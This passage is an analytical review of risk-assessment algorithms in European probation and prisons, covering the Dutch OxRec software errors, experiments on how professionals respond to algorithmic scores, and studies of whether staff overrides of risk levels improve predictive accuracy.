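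Officers could also depart from the OxRec level in their recommendations. Suppose that the level really was wrong in 21 per cent of cases. Officers departed from it in 22 per cent, so they could have caught every wrong level, or caught none and changed only levels that were right. If their departures were unrelated to whether the level was wrong, they would have accepted a wrong level in about 16 of every 100 cases. The similarity between 21 and 22 per cent is a coincidence and does not show which of these happened.

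Some of the scores reached the courts. The Inspectorate found 97 published judgments that refer to an OxRec estimate, and all of them cite the estimate for general reoffending, which the fault affected most. The courts publish only some of their judgments, and a reference to a score does not show that the score changed the sentence. A ministry briefing, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), acknowledges that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial.

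### The replies and the pause

The Inspectorate told the directors of the probation services about its first findings in July 2025. It thought it logical to repair the faults quickly or suspend the tool. The services replied that suspending it would have very serious operational consequences. They kept using the OxRec for another seven months, though they corrected the swapped formulas during that time. At the usual rate, they would have made about 25,000 more assessments in those months.

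A member of parliament later asked why nobody had stopped the tool sooner. State secretary Claudia van Bruggen (2026) answered on 4 March, in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, that a pause affected the daily work of many officers and that new working arrangements took time to prepare. This fits poorly with the description of the OxRec as a mirror. If officers only compared their own judgement with it, they should have been able to work without it fairly soon. But any compulsory step in tens of thousands of reports a year is difficult to remove, whether or not it influences anyone.

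Van Bruggen said that she very much regretted the wrong risk levels, and that it was impossible to establish afterwards whether officers would have given different advice, because nobody can reconstruct the human judgement behind it. She is probably right about individual cases. But the services have been collecting OxRec data since 2018, and if they still have the answers, they could recalculate the scores with the right formulas. That would show how many real people had the wrong level and whether officers departed from wrong levels more often than from right ones. The services could also check whether departures became less frequent after the repair in autumn 2025, as they should have if officers had been noticing the errors.

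In 2020, Seena Fazel, who led the development of the OxRec at Oxford, defended its use in the Netherlands in an article with Marjolein Maas and Ellen Legters, who represented the probation services in the Amsterdam study. Replying to van Dijck, they argued that the professional and the tool should work together, and that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0 to 2 per cent on average. The software faults were discovered five years later. The Inspectorate did not assess the scientific quality of the OxRec, and the swapped formulas were a mistake in the Dutch software, not in Fazel's published model. But the developers were involved in the decision to give everyone 30.75 per cent of the migration weight, as they supplied the number.

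The probation services accepted all the Inspectorate's recommendations. They still maintain that the OxRec was only an aid, and acknowledge that they must keep explaining this to staff. According to the ministry's letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), they also wanted to spare officers from answering for a tool whose reliability was in doubt.

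Since 12 February 2026 officers have prepared their advice with the RISC questionnaire and their own judgement, without the OxRec. The three tools for sexual offending remain in use. A colleague's review, or a rule that two people look at each case, is supposed to protect the quality of the advice. A second reader may catch a missed police report or a weak argument, which the OxRec could not do, but will probably share many of the first officer's assumptions. It is unclear whether the new advice predicts reoffending better or worse than the old. Two-year outcomes for the first people assessed this way will not be available until 2028.

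The services intend to bring the OxRec back after fully checking the software and investigating the neighbourhood and income questions. The ministry expected to update parliament in autumn 2026, but it is unclear whether officers are using the tool again.

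## Experiments on how seeing a score changes judgement

Dutch probation records do not include what officers thought before they saw the OxRec percentage. In an experiment, researchers can ask participants for a prediction, show them the score and then ask again. They can also deliberately show participants a wrong score, which no probation service could do when assessing real suspects.

Psychologists describe several ways a score might affect someone's judgement. People may anchor on the number, whether it is right or wrong. They may take notice of the score only when it conflicts with their view, and then go back to the file. Or they may trust it only when it confirms their view, which is a form of confirmation bias. Someone who has seen a tool make an obvious mistake may stop using it, even if it is still more accurate than they are on average. The remedies differ. For example, hiding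 the score until staff have written down their own view might reduce anchoring, but it would do little for an officer who dismisses every score she disagrees with.

### Catalan professionals and a new RisCanvi formula

Portela, Castillo and colleagues ran the experiment closest to prison work, published in 2024 as *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*. Between December 2020 and July 2021 they tested 609 people online. Of these, 541 were residents of Catalonia recruited through a website that pays people to take part in research. The other 68, chosen for their expertise, were 25 data scientists and 43 "domain experts" with a background in criminology, psychology or social work. The domain experts included 39 professionals who had answered an invitation from the Catalan justice department.

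All participants judged the same 11 cases in random order. The researchers made up the cases by mixing the answers of similar prisoners, so that nobody saw a real person's file. For each case, participants read 23 RisCanvi factors, such as history of violence and response to treatment, and estimated the risk of reoffending within two years. Most participants then saw an algorithm's prediction beside their own and could change theirs. The algorithm used the same factors as RisCanvi, plus age, but the researchers had fitted its weights to data on 597 released prisoners. Its AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the official formula.

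After seeing the algorithm's predictions, domain experts changed 37 per cent of their own, online recruits about 26 per cent and data scientists 13 per cent. Across the domain experts and data scientists, the average AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.71.

Only 3 of the 11 cases were reoffenders, so the AUC is based on just 24 pairs, each with one reoffender and one non-reoffender. The average expert ranked about 15 pairs correctly before seeing the algorithm's prediction and about 17 afterwards, a small improvement of about two pairs. The algorithm ranked 18 correctly.

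The gain also depended on how the researchers displayed the risk. Some participants saw a percentage, and others saw a score from 0 to 10 that ranked the prisoner against others.

| Participants | Percentage: before | Percentage: after | Ranking: before | Ranking: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, main group (25) | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Professionals, later group (14) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
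| Online recruits, second round | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The professionals in the main group who saw percentages ended up slightly above the algorithm's 0.75, by about half a pair out of 24. That difference is too small to show that they combined its prediction with knowledge of their own. An older American study, *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018), combined the predictions of online workers with those of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. The workers and the tool disagreed in many cases, but not in ways that could make the combined prediction significantly better. Those workers were laypeople, so professionals could still do better.

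Other results suggest that participants mainly moved towards the algorithm without knowing when it was right. In the first round, the algorithm's AUC on the selected cases was 0.61, and online recruits who saw its percentages improved from 0.58 to 0.61. The researchers then swapped two cases, which raised the algorithm's AUC to 0.75, and the next recruits improved from 0.58 to 0.67. How far participants moved also depended more on how many cases they had already seen than on whether the algorithm had over- or underestimated the risk. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but a sensible person who assumed that the algorithm was usually right would behave in much the same way.

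Participants' first predictions also drifted towards the algorithm's. By the last few cases, many people were close to its answer before they saw it. They may have learned something useful about which factors matter, or only learned to imitate its predictions. Either way, an officer who has used a tool for years may no longer have an opinion uninfluenced by it, even if her service hides the score until she has written down her own judgement.

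### What the 37 per cent leaves open

Portela and colleagues had too few professionals for a control group, so they used online recruits for comparison. In each of the last two rounds, the 17 recruits who never saw a score had an average AUC of 0.65. Recruits who saw scores had average AUCs between 0.58 and 0.64 for their first predictions and between 0.62 and 0.67 for their final ones, hardly better than those who saw none. The researchers suggest that people made less effort with their first prediction because they expected the algorithm to help them. If the professionals did the same, part of their improvement only made up for that lack of effort.

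The control group also had only one attempt at each case, so some of the gain elsewhere could come from thinking about a case twice, which people can do without an algorithm. A better design would give half of the professionals a second look without the score.

The 37 per cent figure counts all changes equally, so a move from 40 to 38 per cent counts as much as one from 40 to 80. It is also not comparable with the Catalan override rate of 5 per cent or less, because a professional who did nothing in the experiment kept her own prediction, whereas a Catalan prison team that does nothing keeps RisCanvi's level. The experts made no change 63 per cent of the time and the teams make none at least 95 per cent of the time, so part of the difference may be a preference for whatever takes no effort, though the experiment did not test this.

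The answers also had no consequences. No prisoner lost his leave because of them, and nobody had to defend a prediction to a judge or write down reasons for changing it. The whole session, including questionnaires and three practice cases, was meant to take less than half an hour.

Thirteen participants later joined focus groups, where many admitted that they had rushed through the first few cases. They slowed down and reconsidered when the algorithm's prediction was far from their own. Data scientists said they then settled halfway between the two predictions. Professionals sometimes did the same, but kept their first prediction when they felt sure of it. These accounts are the best evidence that people recheck their judgement when the algorithm disagrees with them, though they rely on the memories of a few people. Some professionals also thought they were dealing with the real RisCanvi,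 despite instructions to the contrary, and may have been reacting to years of experience with it. Some described offsetting one RisCanvi answer against another in their real work.

Staff can reasonably save time by checking a risk score only when it conflicts with their own judgement, but they will miss faulty scores that look right, as many of OxRec's faulty scores probably did.

### Judging before or after the score

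Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it helps to judge a case before seeing the computer's answer. They modelled their procedure on RisCanvi, including the option to confirm or change the computer's answer, but asked about guilt instead of reoffending. Their 150 participants, all laypeople from Spain, read three criminal cases with seven witness statements each. A supposed AI system, scripted by the researchers, rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating was right in the first two cases but contradicted the witnesses in the third.

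Half the participants saw the AI's answer first and either confirmed or changed it. They then gave a final judgement with the answer off the screen. The other half did the two steps in the opposite order. The table shows the results for the case where the AI was wrong.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with the AI's answer off the screen | 66% | 37% |
| Right, when confirming or changing the AI's answer | 43% | 34% |
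| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | 14% | 20% |

People who judged the case before seeing the wrong answer did much better than those who saw it first. But many of them abandoned a correct judgement once they saw the wrong answer, and the remaining difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

Most participants who answered wrongly did not adopt the AI's answer. Participants could choose high, medium or low, but the AI's answer was always high or low, so the 67 of the 150 who neither answered correctly nor agreed with the AI must have chosen medium. Two of the seven witness statements were somewhat ambiguous, which made medium a more reasonable choice than it looks. A manager who counted overrides would have found that 125 people rejected the wrong answer and might have been reassured, but only 58 of them gave the right one.

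The second experiment was larger, with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, and used only witness statements that pointed clearly to guilt or innocence. Participants judged nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong, and rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses suggested innocence, people who had not seen the AI's answer gave an average rating of 18, and people who had seen its wrong answer gave 28. When the witnesses suggested guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. Seeing a wrong answer thus moved judgements about ten points towards it, even though the evidence pointed the other way. This is the clearest sign of anchoring in any of these experiments.

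The order again made no difference to the assisted decision. Of the people who judged first, 31 per cent were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 30 per cent of those who saw the AI's answer first. Judging first may also make people less accurate when the AI is right. In the first experiment, 35 per cent of those who judged first were correct in both cases where the AI was right, compared with 63 per cent of those who saw its answer first. This difference disappeared in the second experiment.

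Other researchers have had better results from judging first. Agudo and colleagues cite an American experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, in which people estimated whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. People who made an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate. In another experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues, people asked to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish resisted wrong advice better, but not completely, if they had answered first. Seeing the advice before judging therefore seems to affect people's first judgement a great deal, but their final judgement only sometimes.

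Services that ask officers to judge first may gain nothing if they keep only the final risk level. Storing both judgements would let someone review the cases where an officer changed her mind. Agudo and colleagues go further and propose that the person should decide, the software should act as a second opinion, and an auditor or committee should settle disagreements. Dutch probation already told officers to investigate before they looked at the OxRec result, so storing their first judgement would have been a small addition.

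Laypeople judging invented crimes may not behave like probation officers. Agudo and colleagues defend using laypeople by citing earlier work in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike, but Portela and colleagues conclude that people with relevant expertise predict better and should take part in such tests. The evidence for a difference is fairly weak, because the later group of 14 professionals initially predicted worse than most of the online recruits.

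Agudo and colleagues are also struck by the contrast between their participants, who seldom accepted a wrong answer outright, and Catalan officials, who disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2 per cent of the time according to a 2021 report by Saura and Aragó. But the 3.2 per cent covers every assessment, including the many in which staff had no reason to object, while the experimental figure covers only cases in which the witnesses openly contradicted the computer. The evidence in a prison file rarely contradicts a score so openly.

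### Trusting the advice that fits

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an experiment on confirmation bias among Dutch police officers. The researchers sent it to about 400 officers, and 124 completed at least one of three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer had to help seal off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one of two places to wait for the suspects. The researchers had interviewed police officers beforehand to find out which place most would choose. Cash machine robbers, for example, usually escape by motorway, so a spot near one would seem right to an experienced officer. The system recommended the expected place to some participants and the other place to the rest, with or without a short explanation.

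Officers trusted the recommendation more when it matched professional judgement, by about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Each additional point of trust was associated with roughly 25% higher odds of going where the system recommended.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias and do not trust AI blindly. Their data support a milder conclusion, because officers rated their trust in the unexpected recommendations at 4.7 to 5.0 on average, above the middle of the scale, so they still trusted them to some degree. The researchers also tested a group that got no recommendation, but left it out of the analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses. That group could have shown where officers go without advice, and therefore how often the system changed a decision.

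A probation officer with the same tendency would accept a high score more readily than a low one for a man who already worried her, even if the low score was right. The tendency therefore protects people from some of a tool's errors but leaves their own uncorrected.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which they call selective adherence. Participants read a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiment gave no evidence of automation bias. But in a second experiment, they were readier to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped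 ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find this pattern when they repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits. They suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's finding on automation bias conflicts less with Agudo and colleagues' Spanish results than it seems to, because the two teams made different comparisons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from a computer with advice from a person, so someone who gave in too easily to both would show no bias in their test. Agudo and colleagues compared people who had seen a computer's wrong answer with people who had not. An assessor's trust in a wrong score can harm a prisoner even if the assessor would have trusted a mistaken psychologist just as much.

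Some evidence of selective adherence comes from risk assessment itself. In another American experiment by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues summarise, participants relied more on the algorithm when it predicted a high risk for a black defendant or a low risk for a white one. If European staff did this, a tool with equal error rates for every group could still lead to unequal decisions, because staff would correct its errors for some people and accept them for others.

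Explaining the advice did not help much. The explanations that Dutch officers read, such as a sentence about robbers and motorways, had no significant effect on their trust. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), an experiment with retired police officers and laypeople, a combination of text and pictures made the retired officers trust a crime-prediction system more but did not improve their decisions. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, argue that an explanation should help an officer decide whether to follow, reject or cross-check the advice, and that its effect depends on the task and the organisation. Catalan staff could challenge a level more easily if they saw RisCanvi's weights, but they would not necessarily get better at spotting wrong levels.

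### Distrust, warnings and what staff say they want

Portela and colleagues cite research by Dietvorst and others in which people stopped relying on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it was more accurate than they were. None of the European experiments described here tests this properly. Portela's participants learned the true outcome only in the three practice cases. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, the AI made its mistake in the last case, too late to affect any other decision. In the second, the AI made several mistakes over nine cases, but the researchers did not compare decisions before and after the first mistake.

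People also rarely see a risk tool make a clear mistake, because an unlikely outcome does not prove a prediction wrong. Staff are more likely to lose confidence in a tool when it gives a risk level that looks absurd, as the Catalan judge did when prisoners who had already been out several times were rated high risk.

A service could instead warn staff in advance that a score may be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. A training podcast for Dutch probation officers did nearly the opposite when it compared their own judgement to a coin toss. Testing a warning on these officers would cost little, but a service would also have to check that it did not make them reject good scores.

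Surveys of acceptance mostly show that professionals want a tool to help them but not to decide for them. Portela and colleagues offered participants five levels of automation. Among the domain experts, 48 per cent wanted the computer to suggest one risk level and let the expert choose another, which is how RisCanvi already works. A further 38 per cent wanted it to suggest several options and leave the choice to the expert. Most groups wanted slightly less automation after the experiment than before, and the researchers suggest that disagreeing with the algorithm had convinced people of the need for oversight. The later group of 14 professionals, however, wanted more automation afterwards, with their average rising from 3.0 on the five-point scale to between 3.3 and 3.5.

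Ius_Machina, a Spanish research project on predictive algorithms in courts and prisons, has asked judges and prison professionals more open-ended questions about this. In *Explorando las percepciones de jueces y profesionales penitenciarios*, Contreras Román and Pérez Domínguez (2025) used nominal groups, a method in which participants list their own ideas and then rank everyone's together, to learn which uses of AI seemed most promising and which problems came first. They describe ethical concerns as the central barrier and support for complex decisions as a priority. Staff would find it hardest to tell whether the advice was wrong in these complex decisions.

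People's stated views on automation do not reliably predict how they respond to a score. In the Catalan experiment, the data scientists were more open to automation than the domain experts, yet they changed only 13 per cent of their predictions after seeing the algorithm's. The domain experts, who insisted on keeping the decision for themselves, changed almost three times as many.

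## Whether staff changes make predictions more accurate

Professionals in the Catalan experiment predicted slightly better when they moved their estimates towards the formula's, whereas an officer who overrides a risk level moves away from the formula. To find out whether overrides are right, researchers have to spend a year or two following people whose levels were changed and compare them with people whose levels stayed the same.

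### What a good override looks like

Suppose a tool rates 600 of 1,000 people low risk, of whom 15 per cent reoffend within two years, and 400 high risk, of whom 45 per cent reoffend. These reoffending rates are invented, but the override rates come from a study of 40,539 people in Ontario, *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021). Staff there overrode the tool's risk level in 15.4 per cent of cases, and 94.1 per cent of those overrides raised it. At those rates, staff would raise the level for 145 of the 1,000 people and lower it for 9.

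If 15 per cent of the 145 reoffend, staff have mislabelled ordinary low-risk people. If 45 per cent do, staff have found a higher-risk group that the tool missed. The table shows the effect on both bands, assuming that the 9 people who moved down reoffend at the high band's original rate.

| Share of the 145 who reoffend (imaginary) | Reoffending in the low band | Reoffending in the high band | AUC |
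|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 15% | 45% | 0.68 |
| 15% | 16% | 37% | 0.63 |
| 30% | 11% | 41% | 0.69 |
| 45% | 6% | 45% | 0.74 |

Upward overrides improve the Brier score, the measure of squared error described earlier, only if the reoffending rate of the people moved up is closer to that of the band they join than the band they leave. If "low" stands for a forecast of 15 per cent and "high" for one of 45 per cent, their rate must be above about 30 per cent, the midpoint. The AUC improves at a slightly lower rate, once the people moved up reoffend more often than the 27 per cent average for all 1,000.

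This test is easier than the one for yes-or-no predictions, where staff have to be right more than half the time. Here, 70 of every 100 people an officer moves to a higher risk level can stay out of trouble without her overrides making the levels less accurate.

### Ontario and the US federal system

In Ontario, Orton and colleagues compared the tool's original risk levels with the levels after staff overrides, and found that the adjusted levels generally predicted several types of reoffending less accurately. Staff also used overrides more with some groups than with others, depending on gender, race and the offence. Wormith, one of Orton's co-authors, received royalties from a closely related tool, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

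The largest study, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), examined 259,571 people whom US federal probation officers assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. Two of its four authors worked for the federal courts' administration, which includes the probation office, so the study is not fully independent of the service. The officers used the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which scores 15 factors for a total of 0 to 18. A score of 0 to 5 is low risk, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate, and 13 or more high. The researchers then checked police records for any new arrest within two years, excluding arrests only for breaking the rules of supervision.

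Officers overrode the PCRA level for 10.6 per cent of people, and about 99 per cent of the overrides raised it. Nearly half of the overrides followed a policy that let officers move people with sexual convictions to a higher level whatever their score. A small share followed policies on mental illness, persistent violence and young people with long records. The remaining 13,228 were discretionary, so officers had to justify them in writing. A supervisor had to approve every override.

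The discretionary overrides are the best test of individual judgement. The table's last column gives approximate arrest rates, calculated from the study's regression results, for similar people whose level nobody changed.

| Level after a discretionary override | People | New arrest within two years | Similar people whom the tool put at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 175 | 9.7% | about 7% |
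| Low/moderate | 5,169 | 7.6% | about 17% |
| Moderate | 3,731 | 18.1% | about 27% |
| High | 4,153 | 21.7% | about 37% |

Staff had moved nearly all of the 5,169 people in the second row up from the low band. Their arrest rate was 7.6 per cent, almost the same as that of people who stayed in the low band and less than half that of the band they joined, so these overrides did not make the predictions more accurate.

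Officers also chose how far to raise each person's risk level, which added almost nothing to accuracy. Among people with discretionary overrides, 7.4 per cent of those originally rated low had a new arrest, compared with 20.6 per cent of those rated low/moderate and 29.3 per cent of those rated moderate. If the size of the increase were unrelated to risk, the three upper levels after the overrides would have arrest rates of about 7.6, 17.7 and 21.5 per cent. The actual rates were 7.6, 18.1 and 21.7 per cent, so officers who raised someone by two levels were apparently no better informed than those who raised a similar person by one.

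Within each original band, however, people with a discretionary override had a rearrest rate roughly one to three percentage points higher than similar people without one. Officers may therefore have noticed a real difference in risk but greatly overreacted to it, since the rate in the next band up was about ten points higher.

Cohen and colleagues are more critical of overrides. They report that the odds of a new arrest were about 60 per cent lower for people with overrides than for similar people without, and conclude that officers' fears did not match what people did. But their model compares people at the same final risk level, such as a man whom an officer moved from low to high and men whom the tool itself rated high. The result therefore shows that a "high" rating indicates a much lower risk of rearrest when it comes from an override, not that officers picked out unusually safe people.

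The few downward overrides were more accurate. Officers moved 175 people down to the low band, mostly from low/moderate, and about 17 of them had a new arrest. About 34 would have been arrested at the rates for similar people who stayed in their original bands. The group is small, and officers may have detected fewer offences under lighter supervision, but the group's arrest rate was closer to that of the band they joined than the one they left. Officers may have needed better evidence to lower a level than to raise one.

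### Accuracy before and after

The AUC figures in the federal study cover only people with an override, not the whole caseload.

| Type of override | People | AUC of the tool's level | AUC after the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual offending policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The damage to federal risk assessment as a whole must have been much smaller than the fall from 0.67 to 0.56 suggests, because nine in ten people kept the tool's level. Much of that fall also came from the policy on sexual offending, which put 93 per cent of the people it affected in the high band. A level that nearly everyone shares cannot rank them, so an AUC close to 0.5 was almost inevitable for this group, whatever the officers knew about each case. The fall from 0.67 to 0.63 for discretionary overrides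 is a fairer measure of officers' judgement.

Cohen and colleagues summarise an earlier federal study of 58,524 assessments from August 2012 to December 2013. Officers overrode 9.4 per cent of them, and the people whose assessments were overridden reoffended at about the same rate as others in their original risk band. This supports the later result but does not independently confirm it, because both studies cover the same months.

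The reasons officers gave help explain why their changes added so little. They cited drug or alcohol problems in 25 per cent of the discretionary overrides for which the researchers could identify a reason, mental health in 14 per cent, and non-compliance and violence in 12 per cent each. More than half of the reasons concerned matters that the PCRA already scores, such as drug use, criminal record and unhelpful friends. Officers were counting these facts twice, a mistake HMPPS warns its staff about. If officers were often right that the formula gives addiction too little weight, the people they moved up should have reoffended more, although an officer could still be right about a particular man.

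Other reasons had little to do with a person's risk. Officers cited electronic or other location monitoring, which takes up their time, in about 9 per cent of the discretionary overrides, and cited the person being new to supervision in about as many. Raising the level may have been a sensible way to get more hours for these cases, but it made the level a worse guide to reoffending.

### Sexual offending and the exceptions

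Staff override risk levels especially often when someone has committed a sexual offence. In a 2012 Canadian study by Wormith and colleagues, as summarised by Cohen and colleagues, staff overrode the level for 35 per cent of 1,905 people with sexual convictions and 15 per cent of 24,245 others. The overrides made predictions less accurate for every type of reoffending the researchers measured. In a 2016 study of 388 young Canadians, staff overrode the level for 74 per cent of those who had committed sexual offences and 42 per cent of the rest. Every override in that study raised the level, and predictions of sexual, violent and non-violent reoffending all became less accurate.

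The young people's assessors used the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (YLS/CMI), which is related to the Ontario tool. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* found more upward overrides for young people with worse ratings on criminal history, friends, personality and attitudes. The tool already scores all four, so double counting is probably a problem here too.

In a 2018 Canadian study by Guay and Parent, assessors overrode 6.5 per cent of 3,646 risk levels, lowering 144 and raising 93. Predictive accuracy, measured by AUC, still fell among the people whose levels they changed. Excessive caution cannot fully explain that fall, and the result is also a reason not to make too much of the 175 successful downward changes in the federal study.

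The other study, McCafferty's *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* (2015), examined a weighted sample of 11,008 young people in Ohio, where staff overrode 7 per cent of risk levels. Accuracy was slightly lower after the overrides, but the difference could have been due to chance. With so few overrides, even rather bad ones would barely affect overall accuracy.

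None of the studies Cohen and colleagues review found that staff changes clearly made predictions more accurate. The studies are not all independent, since Wormith worked on several of them and two of the Canadian samples are so similar in size that they probably overlap. All of the results are North American. European staff may have different training, caseloads and reasons for changing a risk level, and few European services have anything like the federal policy on sexual offending.

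### What Europe has measured

The closest European equivalent to the North American studies comes from Scotland. In *The Use of the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (YLS/CMI)*, Vaswani (2014) examined more than 1,100 assessments of young people. The tool predicted reoffending well for both sexes, but often less accurately when practitioners used the override. This suggests that the pattern is not confined to North America. However, the evidence concerns teenagers, and Vaswani called for more research into how practitioners apply their judgement.

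For adults, the best European data come from England and Wales, where Moore and two colleagues tested how well RoSH ratings predicted grave offences. They followed 205,448 people for two years after an assessment and counted new convictions for homicide, attempted murder, wounding, rape, arson, robbery and aggravated burglary. They compared the ratings with the OASys Violence Predictor (OVP1), a score based on criminal history and the assessors' answers about current problems. For a fair comparison, they divided the OVP1 scores into four bands, each containing as many people as the corresponding RoSH level.

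| Level | People | Grave reoffending, by staff rating | Grave reoffending, by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 96,271 | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Medium | 95,412 | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| High | 13,341 | 5.0% | 9.7% |
| Very high | 424 | 5.4% | 21.0% |

The staff ratings had an AUC of 0.60, and the scores had an AUC of 0.70. The people staff rated high or very high included 12 per cent of those who later committed a grave offence, while a group of the same size with the highest scores included 24 per cent. Since the score depends partly on answers that staff enter, they had often recorded useful information and then used it poorly in their ratings, much as Meehl would have predicted.

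These figures do not measure overrides, however. The assessments date from 2002 to 2008, and HMPPS's predecessor introduced OVP1 only in August 2009, so the assessors had no OVP1 score to override. Assessors now start from a computed score and might do better. The lower AUC also does not show whether a rating adds information to the score. Among men with the same medium score, those with a high rating may be more dangerous, even if ratings alone predict poorly.

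The formulas have their own weaknesses. Craik, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Revalidation*, checked the predictors used in England and Wales against the records of people on probation in 2018. Most of the predictors ranked people well and predicted about the right amount of reoffending. But the two predictors of sexual reoffending gave estimates that were much too low. An officer who rated every man with a sexual conviction as higher risk than his score indicated might therefore have come closer to the true rate, even without any idea which men would reoffend. Correcting the formula would raise the estimates more consistently, since the result would not depend on which officer assessed each man.

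### Judgement with more structure

An officer who adds a sentence to justify an override is exercising much less careful judgement than German courts expect of the experts who advise them on releasing serious offenders. Dahle (2008), a psychologist at the Charité hospital in Berlin, explains in *Grundlagen der Kriminalprognose* that German criminal law requires a forecast fitted to the individual and does not let experts rely on an actuarial tool alone. Dahle sets out a four-step method.

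The expert first reconstructs the man's life and offences and works out why he offended. She then examines how the relevant traits have changed since, and assesses his condition now. Finally, she considers the circumstances he is likely to face after release, and what supervision or help could stop him reoffending.

In the second step, an expert who wants to lower a score because a prisoner is doing well has to ask whether the improvement concerns a cause of his offending. Suppose a man has committed all his assaults while drunk. A carpentry qualification may make little difference to his risk if he still drinks.

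This method uses statistical tools as a check. If a tool lists a risk factor that the expert has not considered, she finds out whether it matters in this case. Dahle also notes that many of the clinical judgements in the older research were more or less intuitive, so their poor results do not necessarily apply to a method like his. That is a reasonable objection to using Meehl's studies against German court experts. It gives little support to overrides by a probation officer who has only an hour, because these probably resemble the intuitive judgements more closely.

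Reviews of structured professional judgement have a related problem. Orton and colleagues point out that several meta-analyses tested these tools by adding up the ratings as if they were a formula, or by reducing the results to low risk and everything else. This tests the list of factors more than the assessor's final decision. In an unpublished 2017 doctoral thesis, Chevalier did review final ratings and found that they predicted reoffending, but this does not show that they predicted it better than a formula would. Guy's 2008 survey, described earlier, found neither approach clearly better. Structured judgement has a respectable record as a method in its own right, but that record is not evidence for changing an actuarial risk level after it has been calculated.

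### Could supervision explain the poor results?

People with a higher risk level usually get more supervision. If an officer raises someone's level and the extra supervision prevents that person from reoffending, the officer's correct prediction will look like a false alarm.

Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15.0 per cent under both the original and the adjusted risk levels. Their argument fails because both totals count the same people and the same arrests, so they would be equal however many offences supervision had prevented.

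In their data, people whom officers moved from low to low/moderate had a new arrest less than half as often as people whom the tool had put there (7.6 against about 17 per cent), although both groups should have received about the same supervision. Even if that supervision would have prevented every arrest among ordinary low-risk people, the halfway point between their rate and the low/moderate rate would be 8 or 9 per cent, still above the rate for those moved up. These overrides could pass the test only if supervision worked much better on the people moved up than on those already in the band. The objection is stronger for people whom officers moved to moderate, whose overrides would pass the test if the extra supervision cut arrests by about a third.

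Moore tested the objection directly for RoSH ratings, using 42,631 people whose sentences, such as unpaid work or a curfew, involved no supervision or treatment. If supervision had made the ratings look less accurate than they were, the ratings should have predicted better in this group. The AUCs were the same as before, 0.60 for the ratings and 0.70 for the score. But staff had rated only 560 of these people high or very high, so the result mainly concerns the difference between low and medium ratings.

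The main English sample may be biased in another way. The researchers left out people recalled to prison before any grave offence. If officers had correctly judged that some of these people were about to commit one, the analysis lost some of the most accurate ratings. This should matter much less for people who were not under supervision, yet the gap was just as wide for them.

Supervision can also make upward overrides look more accurate than they were, because someone who sees a probation officer every week has more chances to get caught. The federal study reduced this bias by leaving out arrests for breaking supervision rules, but some may remain.

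### Rare and serious offences

An officer may raise a man's level because she fears that he will kill his former partner. If he then commits no offence, or is caught shoplifting, she learns little about whether her fear was reasonable. The federal study counted any arrest for a felony or misdemeanour, so it is a poor test of overrides based on how serious an offence might be. Frechette and Lussier (2023), in *Betting Against the Odds*, examined 15,744 people in Quebec and concluded that overrides, which were rare there, arose from a perceived gap between predicting risk and managing it. Staff who see the level as a plan for managing someone may not be trying to predict his next arrest.

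The objection explains less of the other evidence. The Canadian studies of sexual offending found worse predictions of violent and sexual reoffending too, and the English ratings, which are meant to assess serious harm, predicted grave offences poorly. When Moore used a different definition, limited to homicide, wounding and sexual offences involving contact, the figure for staff ratings rose from 0.60 to 0.61 and the figure for OVP1 fell from 0.70 to 0.67. Staff therefore compared somewhat better on a list with more sexual offences, which OVP1 was not built to predict, but OVP1 was still more accurate.

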